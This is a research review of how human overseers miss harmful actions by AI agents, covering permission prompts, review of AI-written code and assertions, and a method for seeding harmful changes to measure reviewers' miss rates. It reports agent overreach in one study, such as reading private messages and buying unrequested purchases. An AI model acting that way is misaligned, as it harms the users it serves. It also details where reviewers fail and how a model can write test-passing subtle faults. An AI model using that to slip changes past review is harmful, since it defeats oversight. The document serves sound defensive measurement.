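Fewer prompts should leave people more time and attention for each one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared two ways of reducing prompts with asking about every action. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and other everyday tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other 7, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

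One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions. It let 8 go ahead and sent the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

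| | Approving every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. After adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve each action (95% range 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

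The rules themselves allowed little overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions to later prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked another 31.

The 66.8% rate covers only actions that participants had chosen to decide case by case. People who firmly objected to an action could block it with a "never" rule, which removed it from the calculation. This does not explain the whole difference between the groups, because 60.4% of all overreach actions went ahead, still far more than in the other groups.

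Yan's data do not show why people with standing rules approved more. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, so they relaxed when a prompt appeared. They may also have taken the assistant's request as a sign that it was following their rules. They did not reliably follow their own earlier preferences, approving 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach actions that they had said before the task should never happen. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

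Yan later added people only to the group with standing rules, so assignment to groups was not fully random. The result was similar among the 94 people from the original random assignment, although only 16 of them had standing rules. The study lasted about 11 minutes and nobody risked real money or data, so it can't show whether people write better rules with experience.

The false-accept rate also depends on which actions count as harmful. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed it to post publicly that they were travelling. Both actions count as overreach because nobody requested them, but the phone call is hardly dangerous. Excluding the call lowers the false-accept rates at prompts to 32%, 40% and 61%.

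### Why the rates range from 24% to 86%

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect a false-accept rate.

| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | 86% | 24–55% | 40–67% |
| Harmful share of prompts | One per session, so under 2% after 50 prompts | 50% | 39–70% |
| Participants | Paid testers | Volunteers | People outside software |
| Main task | Coding | Judging requests | Supervising an assistant |
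| Harmful request | A clearly dangerous command | An action that broke the user's instructions | An action beyond the user's request |

Anthropic's conditions were closest to ordinary use of a coding agent. Its testers were busy with something else when the prompt appeared, and almost every earlier prompt was presumably harmless. Hossain and colleagues' participants only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. The wrong-approval rates from that study are useful for comparing screens but are probably far lower than the rates in real work.

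Rarity may account for much of the gap, since people become more reluctant to report a problem they seldom see. Participants who used Hossain and colleagues' simplest screen had a d′ of 1.26. Someone equally good at recognising harm, but so reluctant to refuse that they rejected only 0.9% of harmless commands, would approve 86% of dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers may therefore have been no worse at recognising danger than those participants.

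Yan's results show no sign of such an effect. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts after automated review and 39% when people approved every action, yet people approved slightly more of it after automated review (46% versus 40%). That difference could easily be due to chance, and a handful of prompts may be too few for people to learn how common overreach is.

Inattention could produce the same 86% without any change in reluctance. If 70% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command without reading it, and the other 30% read it and refused it as often as Hossain and colleagues' first group refused unsafe requests, the false-accept rate would be about 86%. Recording how long each tester looked at the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. Making harmful commands seem more common might help a reluctant reader, but a better description of the command won't help someone who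 doesn't read the prompt.

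## What studies of code reviewers have found

Unlike someone answering a permission prompt, someone reviewing a code change can read the surrounding code, run the change on their own inputs and question the author. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had all these options for code that an AI agent had written, but they still handed over 61% of the programs that had a silent defect. Older research on human-written code suggests some reasons.

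### Reading speed and the size of a change

The best-known figures on reading speed come from Cisco. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers there reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, using a tool made by SmartBear. SmartBear analysed the 2,500 reviews, which covered 3.2 million lines of code. The summary of this analysis, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, recommends three limits.

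| Limit | Reason |
|---|---|
| 200 lines per review, or 400 at most | Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines in larger changes |
| 400–500 lines per hour | Faster reviewers found fewer defects per 1,000 lines |
| 60 minutes per review | Reading 400 lines at 400 lines per hour takes an hour |

The third limit is inferred from the other two, not from measuring how Cisco's reviewers did after an hour. The first two depend on defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, which is not a detection rate. Suppose a 200-line change and a 1,000-line change each contain 10 defects, because most of the longer one only renames things. A reviewer who finds 6 in each has a detection rate of 60% for both, but the defect density is 30 in the short change and 6 in the long one. People also read easy code faster, so low density at high speed may partly mean that there was less to find.

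The Cisco study also defined "defect" broadly. According to the blog mikeconley.ca, the analysts didn't fully trust the defects developers had logged, so they read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review. This presumably included a lot of tidying. SmartBear has also advised developers that a review within its limits finds 70–90% of defects, but the Cisco data cannot show this because nobody knew how many defects the reviewers had missed.

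Kemerer and Paulk came closer to measuring a detection rate in 2009. They analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, by developers whose training method required them to review their own work before testing it. Later steps exposed many of the defects that a review had missed, so the researchers could calculate what share of the known defects the review had found. Developers who read at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code, and reading speed still mattered after the researchers allowed for ability. However, defects that also passed the later tests were not counted, so the study provides little evidence about silent defects.

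### File order and security instructions

Review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically. In 2022, Fregnan, Braz and others examined about 219,000 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files near the top of the list received more comments. They then had 106 people review a change with two planted defects, and swapped the positions of the two faulty files for some reviewers. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of the reviewers found that defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

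In another 2022 experiment, Braz and others asked 150 developers to review code with planted vulnerabilities. Telling them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find one. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change.

Instructions to look for a problem cannot help reviewers who don't recognise it. In an earlier experiment by Braz and others, 146 people reviewed code that failed to check its input safely. Many who missed the vulnerability at first found it once the researchers warned them it was there, but 60 people (41%) could not find it even then. A false-accept rate therefore includes misses by reviewers who weren't looking for the fault and by reviewers who wouldn't have recognised it. If reviewers are told the purpose of the measurement, some of the first group will find the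 fault, and the measured rate will underestimate the rate in ordinary work.

### Silent defects in an AI agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each completed six short tasks in which an AI agent wrote one function. Participants could read, edit and run the function or ask the agent about it. The function had to pass automated checks before they could submit it. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

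For each participant, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code with a silent defect in two others. In the remaining two, its code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the last three tasks.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, with one result missing. The 43 they did not fix give a false-accept rate of 61%, with a 95% range of about 49% to 71% if every task counts as independent. However, reviewers normally have to reject a bad change, not repair it. In four cases the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it, and counting those as rejections would lower the rate to 55%.

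In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than trust the checks, such as rerunning an example. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each unsuccessful attempt stopped.

| What the participant did | Defects left in |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
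| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

One task was to add up each customer's charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither the example supplied with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal this. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In two-thirds of the failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement in this way. The number of tests a reviewer runs or questions they ask is therefore a poor measure of whether they would have caught a defect.

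The defects also differed greatly in difficulty.

| What the faulty code did | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged two classes when one began just as the other ended | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Kept the first waiting-list request it read instead of the earliest one made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
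| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Each percentage is imprecise, but chance cannot plausibly explain the whole gap between 8% and 75%. The overall false-accept rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. If they had replaced the task about merging classes with one as easy as the task about refunds, the rate would have been 49% instead of 61%.

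Participants' confidence ratings were almost no help in identifying the failures. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in. Seeing their results halfway through did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. But people use such scales differently, so a high rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

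Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. The longer figure includes time spent repairing the code, so the difference does not by itself show that reviewers need more time. Participants also spent longer on the class-merging task (8.7 minutes on average) than on the refund task (6.1 minutes), yet only one person fixed the class-merging defect. More time may help people who know what to test, but it did not help most participants on the class-merging task.

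The false-accept rate fell from 72% in the first round of three tasks to 49% in the second. Participants were about equally likely to do extra checking in both rounds, but they recognised more of the defects in the second. By then they had seen their first-round results, and one said the experience had made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. The first round is probably closer to ordinary work, in which reviewers don't expect anyone to have planted a defect.

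In a real queue, the figure might be even higher than 72%, because people tend to miss more when faults are rare, and half of the programs that passed the checks as the agent first wrote them had a silent defect. It might also be lower, because nobody would ever use these programs, and one participant said they had put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Professional reviewers might also do better. People who rated themselves as beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The results also don't show how often the same people would have rejected correct code (the false-reject rate).

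Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether people were more careful after a visible failure. Overall, participants fixed silent defects about equally often before and after it. But they fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came in the next task, and only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Perhaps a failure makes people suspicious until a single success reassures them, but this is tentative because the 9% comes from six people. The two groups also faced a different mix of tasks, although the gap in fix rates remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

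### AI-written assertions

One proposal for reducing review work is to have people check a short statement of what the code should do instead of the code itself. An assertion is such a statement written as runnable code that raises an error if the result breaks the stated rule. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions. Each programmer saw 10 short functions and decided whether an AI-written assertion described each one correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong.

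Participants accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6. If people with the same sensitivity were more reluctant to object and rejected only 3% of correct work, they would accept about 90% of incorrect work. The 90% figure is calculated rather than observed in the experiment, but it shows how high the false-accept rate could be in a queue where reviewers approve nearly everything.

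One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the incorrect assertion gave the result as [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. For a function that matches brackets, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one, so participants were mostly rejecting whichever assertion they saw.

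Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took an average of 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds, or 27% longer, to catch one. In the experiment with the coding agent, catching a defect took 86% longer than missing it. Participants did not have to repair the assertions, so the smaller gap for assertions suggests that repair time accounted for much of the gap in the coding agent experiment.

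Kaufman and Murali also added AI-written explanations to most of the assertions. Accurate explanations had no clear benefit, although the researchers had expected them to help. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% with no explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete explanations than with exact ones. Participants also felt more confident with incomplete explanations than with none.

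At Cisco, reviewers found hardly any defects in the 15% of changes that the author had annotated before review. Authors may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers may have checked only that the code matched the notes. SmartBear examined 300 such reviews and favoured the first explanation. AI agents usually describe their own changes in pull requests, but these descriptions are weaker evidence of careful checking because no person had to reread the code to write them.

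In a follow-up study, 10 programmers talked through 50 judgments of assertions. They relied on intuition in 12 of these and got 7 of the 12 wrong. When they judged an assertion to be incorrect, they had usually worked through an example that would break it. But they mostly did this to confirm a suspicion, so they often did not test faulty assertions that looked right.

The two experiments had different results on whether experience helps. In one, people who rated their Python skill higher did better at checking an agent's code. In the other, Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or Python expertise improved judgments of assertions. The first result came from 36 people and was barely statistically significant, so it doesn't justify assuming that senior reviewers will catch most silent defects. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes,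 but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

### The effort of checking

Checking AI-written code can also be tiring. CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* summarises an experiment by Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang, in which 60 people completed three Python tasks, either without AI or with one of three kinds of AI assistance based on the same model. AI made them faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. But the researchers also built an index of "verification load", which used pauses, failures, rewritten code and switches between activities to estimate how much checking and repair people did. This load partly explained why stress and fatigue grew from task to task.

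*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased the mental load of people trying to understand code. It attributes the increase to their having to compare the code with what the AI had told them, as well as understand it. The extra load was similar for short and long pieces of code, and people who knew the programming language better also experienced it. The experiments' findings on workload may differ because they measured different things. Writing code with help can be easier overall even if reading it with help takes more concentration.

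Neither result is a false-accept rate, and it is only a guess that the extra effort makes reviewers miss more faults. The experiments that measured missed faults were too short to test this. One had six tasks per person. Kaufman and Murali limited theirs to 10 assertions because pilot participants began to lose attention after that, and a busy reviewer may have to judge more than 10 changes in a day. None of these experiments varied the length of the queue.

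### Stated caution and approvals without comment

Reviewers say they are wary of AI-written changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, more than three-quarters of whom had reviewed at least 10 AI-written pull requests. The researchers asked respondents how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated tests had passed.

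| Type of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring that should not affect behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest drop was for restructuring, where caution is sensible because tests often cannot prove that a program still behaves as before. However, the question about AI-written changes always came second and specifically mentioned explanation from a person. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that both features may have widened the gaps.

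Records of actual reviews suggest much less caution, at least for one kind of file, than a 5% rate of accepting security changes without asking for an explanation would imply. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed the instruction files of AI agents. These files contain ordinary sentences that tell an agent how to work on a project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. Automated tests cannot determine whether a new instruction is right, so review is the only real check.

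Yang and colleagues found that about 72% of the pull requests they studied received no substantive review, meaning that no reviewer raised a specific concern about the instructions. Some had no effective review at all. In others, reviewers commented only on files other than the instructions, which 69% of the pull requests also changed. The study included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, so the share without substantive review is probably higher among all pull requests that change instructions.

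Two-thirds of the pull requests showed no sign of AI authorship, so trust in AI alone does not explain this result. Approving without comment was also common in earlier research on ordinary pull requests. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which 65% had no comments and 18% received little more than "looks good to me".

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have found nothing wrong or discussed it with the author in person, so the approval is not necessarily a false accept. The survey and the records also cover different people and kinds of change, so they do not prove that anyone failed to do what they said they would. Still, reviewers' own survey answers are not enough for a team to assume that they are careful.

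It is also unclear whether reviewers are becoming more or less careful with AI-written code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. But they also cite a study by Yu and others that followed individual reviewers and found that approvals rose and comments fell over time. Both findings could be true if more changes are being reviewed, but less thoroughly.

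Agarwal and colleagues report that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

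## Running the measurement on AI-written code and configuration

Most of the experiments on permission prompts and code used short tasks and people recruited for the purpose. A team that wants to know how often its own reviewers approve harmful changes has to plant some in their ordinary queue. Programmers call this error seeding. Harlan Mills of IBM described it in 1972 as a way to estimate how many faults remain in a program. The arithmetic is that of capture–recapture, with the seeded changes as the marked animals:

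real harmful changes reviewed ≈ real harmful changes rejected × seeded changes reviewed / seeded changes rejected

Suppose reviewers reject 80 of 100 seeded harmful changes, and the team confirms that they also rejected 16 real ones. If they catch both kinds at the same rate, they saw about 20 real ones and approved 4. But Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, points out that seeding assumes planted faults are representative of real ones. If reviewers caught only 40% of the real harmful changes, the same 16 rejections would mean they saw 40 and approved 24. Most of the work therefore goes into making the seeded changes realistic.

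### Choosing the kinds of harm

The team first lists the harmful AI-written changes it knows about from incidents, reverts and rechecks, and groups them by what went wrong. *Fixed or Deleted* (2026), which planted defects in 25 of 30 pull requests to copies of open-source projects, provides one useful division. Some defects were visible in the code alone, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Others broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on console output in certain code. Rule-breaking changes need a separate false-accept rate because catching them depends on knowing the rule.

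Dangerous changes also need their own approval rate, but planting them in their natural proportion gives too few to measure it well. If wrong changes are nine times as common as dangerous ones, only about 32 of 323 seeded changes would be dangerous. Planting equal numbers of each and reweighting the results to the natural mix works better. If reviewers approve 20% of dangerous changes and 35% of wrong ones, the simple average is 27.5%, but the rate for the natural mix is 33.5%.

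### Making a harmful change that passes its tests

The best starting point is a real AI-written change that has passed its tests and that the team believes is correct. Someone then alters it slightly. In this example, the code decides who may delete a document:

```python
allowed = user.is_admin or doc.owner == user            # AI-written
allowed = user.is_admin or doc.owner.team == user.team  # seeded
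```

Both versions pass if the tests try only an administrator, the owner and a person from another team, even though the seeded version also lets everyone on the owner's team delete the document.

A language model can produce such alterations in bulk if it can see the tests. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave five models short Python functions and asked them to add a subtle fault to each. A much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the fault was real. This table shows how often an attempt passed the original tests but failed a hidden one.

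| Method | HumanEval functions | MBPP functions |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Model does not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Fixed rules, such as changing a number | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The models had to make a small edit that kept the function's inputs, avoided obvious crashes and caused a failure on valid input. These instructions also suit seeding. The success rate will probably be lower on real changes, which may span several files and have far more tests than the three to eight these functions had on average. A lower rate matters little, because the team can discard every attempt that fails a test.

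A fault that passes the tests may still be easy for a person to see. Kiele and colleagues found that faults produced by different methods failed a similar share of the hidden tests. A model asked to hide a fault may also make different mistakes from an agent trying to do the job properly. The seeded set should therefore include some real harmful changes that the team caught earlier, adapted to the current code. If reviewers catch 75% of the altered changes but only 50% of the real ones, the altered ones are too easy.

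Seeded changes should also go through any AI review tool that ordinary changes go through, because human reviewers see only the changes that tool accepts. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, three Claude models reviewed 55 wrong patches at three effort settings and accepted between 45% and 78% of them. Seeded changes that skip AI review will be easier to catch, on average, than the harmful changes that reach human reviewers.

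### Confirming the harm and grading its difficulty

Two experts should check each seeded change under the labelling rules described earlier, with a test that fails on the seeded version and passes on the original. *Fixed or Deleted* had a check for each defect before the pull request opened, and the check had to find the defect in the changed code but not in the original code. Shen and colleagues ran both sets of tests three times on every patch, which guards against tests that fail at random. They still discarded three good patches because of an error in the program that read the test results, so a person should look at any surprising result.

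In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an expert took about five minutes to confirm each pair of a clean and a defective program. At that speed, two experts who each checked all 323 changes would need 54 hours in total. But the programs were short, and the expert knew which version was supposed to be defective, so a safer estimate is 15 minutes per expert for each change, or about 160 hours in total.

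Experts should drop any change whose harm is open to dispute, because disagreement over what counts as harmful can overturn a result. When Shen and colleagues left out the 32 wrong patches whose problem reports might not have required the missing behaviour, their data no longer supported either of their two hypotheses about accuracy.

The experts also grade how hard each fault is to see, before any reviewer meets it. A scale from 1 to 10 works if everyone uses the same reference points:

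| Score | What the reviewer must do to see the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the changed line |
| 4 | Compare two parts of the change |
| 7 | Open code outside the change |
| 10 | Know a rule that the code does not state |

The team also needs seeded changes made by the same process but with a harmless alteration, and should check these as carefully as the harmful ones. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on 65 planted defects and 69 supposedly clean changes. Three of the models were counted as wrongly rejecting clean changes 113 times, but most of their objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or code, so some of those rejections were arguably fair.

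### Configuration changes

Configuration needs its own seeded changes and its own wrong-approval rate, separate from those for code. A configuration change is often a line or two long and may have no tests beyond a check that the file is valid. Three kinds of fault account for much of the risk.

| What changes | Ordinary AI-written change | Seeded version |
|---|---|---|
| A value | Waits 30 seconds for the database | Waits 30 milliseconds |
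| An access right | Lets a reporting program read the sales table | Lets it read every table |
| The number of systems affected | Applies a new setting in one test region | Applies it in every region |

Each seeded version is a valid file, so a validator would accept it. The experts can confirm the harm by applying the change to an isolated copy of the system or by writing down exactly what would go wrong.

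It is worth testing separately whether reviewers take more care when a change affects more systems. The team can put the same wrong timeout into two changes, one that reaches a single server and one that reaches all of them, and assign them to reviewers at random. If reviewers approve both equally often, they aren't taking extra care when more is at stake, even if they say in surveys that they do. A combined average would hide this, and the difference matters because a wrong timeout that may be a nuisance on one server could cause an outage if it reached all of them.

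### Consent and the Linux dispute

Reviewers should agree to the measurement before anyone plants faulty changes. In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent faulty patches to Linux kernel developers from anonymous email addresses to study whether harmful changes could get through review. The developers did not know they were taking part in research.

The program committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the paper, objected to the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of introducing faults into critical software. It concluded that an experiment on a simulated project would have produced equal or better science with much less potential for harm. The university's ethics board had decided that the work was not human-subjects research, but it did so only after the conference had accepted the paper, and the researchers had not described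 their experiment in enough detail.

None of the three faulty patches entered the kernel. Linux's Technical Advisory Board still had to re-review 435 contributions associated with the University of Minnesota, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The university apologised for the extra work in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). In the letter withdrawing their paper, Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that they should have asked community leaders to approve the goals and methods beforehand.

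LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) says the board recommended a guide for researchers. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require anyone studying developers' behaviour to get explicit agreement from each developer involved and to disclose the research fully to them. Approval from the community's leaders is not enough, because developers who accept patches have agreed to receive good-faith contributions, not deliberately flawed ones.

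A company measuring its own staff, by contrast, controls the code and can stop a planted change from going live. It should still follow the same principle, because employees may find it hard to refuse a manager. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command should collect consent and handle withdrawals.

The team can fully disclose the measurement to reviewers without saying which changes are seeded. Airport screeners know that some threats on their screens are fake, and still have to look for them. Reviewers should know when the measurement starts and ends, what the team will record, who will see it and when they will learn their results. They should also know that no seeded change can reach users. The team can withhold the seeding rate, the kinds of fault and when seeded changes will appear, as long as reviewers have agreed to this.

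Telling reviewers about the test may make them more careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more. If the false-accept rate rises over the first few weeks, the novelty may be wearing off, and the later weeks are a better guide. A team could also keep seeding flawed changes permanently, as airports do with their own tests. Awareness of the test would then be part of ordinary work, so the measured rate would reflect reviewers' actual working conditions.

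The team should share each reviewer's score only with that reviewer. At realistic seeding rates, individual scores are too unreliable for decisions about one person, and a reviewer who fears punishment can improve their score by rejecting anything doubtful. Reviewers who decline to take part may differ from those who agree, so the team should report how many declined.

### Placing the changes and recording decisions

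Preparation takes days, so seeded changes should come from tasks that can wait. Each then follows the same path:

1. Software picks a random moment to submit the change. The usual system assigns the reviewer.
2. The change appears under the AI agent's normal account, with a typical size and number of files. It keeps the description that the agent wrote for the correct version, because an agent that makes an honest mistake also describes what it meant to do.
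3. A lock prevents anyone from merging or deploying the change, whatever the reviewer decides. The list of locked changes sits outside the code repository, where reviewers can't see it.
4. After the reviewer's first decision, a coordinator withdraws the seeded change and sends the correct version to another reviewer.
5. When the measurement ends, the coordinator shows each reviewer the seeded changes they judged and explains the faults.

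The team should first test the lock with a harmless change. The lock must cover the deployment system as well as the merge button, because some systems apply new configuration automatically. Others run a proposed change before anyone approves it, for instance to show a preview of a website. Seeded changes must also be harmless when run this way, and must never contain working passwords.

Revealing the test only at the end keeps feedback from changing how reviewers work. The one exception should be when a reviewer raises an alarm about a seeded change. The coordinator then has to explain at once, so that colleagues don't waste time investigating an attack that never happened.

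For each decision, the team records the workload details listed earlier (including the position in the session), the number of changes waiting, and how long the reviewer had the change open. The team must record reading time separately from waiting time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on the code, yet the delay before a review grew about 3.5-fold. A team that treated this delay as reading time would think its reviewers had become more careful.

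The reason for each rejection also matters, because a reviewer who rejects a seeded change over a badly named variable may approve it once the agent fixes the name. Two people who don't know the reviewer's identity should therefore decide whether each rejection identified the planted fault. If reviewers reject 70 of 100 seeded changes but identify the fault in only 55, the results should include both the false-accept rate of 30% and the share of faults they missed, 45%. According to the conference committee, the Linux developers likewise rejected the three faulty patches for reasons that did not necessarily concern the faults.

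The final conversation can help explain why reviewers missed faults. Before revealing a fault, the coordinator tells the reviewer that something is wrong and asks them to look again. A reviewer who now finds the fault probably wasn't looking for it the first time, and one who still can't may lack the knowledge to recognize it. *Comprehension Audits* proposes a related check for AI-written research, in which the people responsible explain the work to independent auditors without help from AI. A team could do the same with a few real changes that its reviewers approved.

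### How many seeded changes to plant

To estimate a false-accept rate *F* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, a team needs

*n* = 1.96² × *F*(1 − *F*) / *e*²

Estimating a wrong-approval rate near 30% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or 323 seeded changes. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

Comparing two levels of workload requires a different formula. If the false-accept rates are *F*₁ and *F*₂, each workload band needs

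*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*F*₁(1 − *F*₁) + *F*₂(1 − *F*₂)] / (*F*₁ − *F*₂)²

The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning the comparison will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. It takes 136 seeded changes per band to tell a wrong-approval rate of 20% from one of 35%, but about 1,090 to tell 20% from 25%, so few teams will be able to detect a small effect of workload.

Dividing by the seeded share of the queue gives the number of changes that people have to review.

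| Aim | Seeded changes | Changes reviewed at 1% seeding | Changes reviewed at 3% seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 30% to within 5 points | 323 | 32,300 | 10,800 |
| Tell 20% from 35% | 136 per band | 13,600 per band | 4,500 per band |
| Show that the rate is below 5%, if reviewers miss none | 60 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if reviewers miss none | 300 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

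Twenty reviewers who each judge ten changes a day would need 136 working days to compare two workload bands at 1% seeding, and about 45 at 3%. The higher rate is more practical, but it requires a larger correction for how seeding changes reviewers' behaviour.

The last two rows use the rule of three. If reviewers catch all *n* seeded changes, their true false-accept rate is still unlikely to be 0%. At 95% confidence, it could be as high as about 3/*n*, because reviewers with that rate would have about a 5% chance of catching them all. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* mentions the "29 out of 29" method for crack inspection, which uses the same arithmetic. An inspector who finds only 90% of cracks has a 4.7% chance of finding 29 in a row.

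All these formulas assume that each decision is independent, but several decisions by one person are not. If true false-accept rates differ between reviewers, then

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of seeded changes per reviewer and ρ is the variance of reviewers' true rates divided by *F*(1 − *F*). If the average rate is 30% and reviewers' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is about 0.05. Fifty reviewers who judge 10 seeded changes each then supply 500 decisions, worth about 345 independent ones. Twenty reviewers who judge 25 each also supply 500, but these are worth only 227. To reach 323, those twenty people would have to judge about 80 each.

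This allowance applies when the reviewers represent a larger group, such as everyone the company might hire. A team can leave it out if it only wants the rate for its current reviewers and gives each a fair share of the seeded changes. It is also mostly unnecessary for comparing workloads if every reviewer works in both bands, because differences between reviewers then largely cancel out.

Showing the same seeded change to several reviewers also increases the number of decisions needed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% across six tasks, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.15. At that ρ, if five reviewers judge each seeded change, the team needs about 520 decisions instead of 323, but has to prepare only 104 changes. That may be worthwhile where experts' time is scarcer than reviewers'.

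Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows the problem with using too few distinct cases. Kwon compared four versions of an AI review system on the same 8 cases. One version made no errors in 178 claims, but Kwon declined to use the rule of three because the claims were not independent. Kwon also calculated that a simple test of which version won more cases could be significant only if at least 6 of the 8 cases differed, all in the same direction, which left almost no chance of detecting a real improvement.

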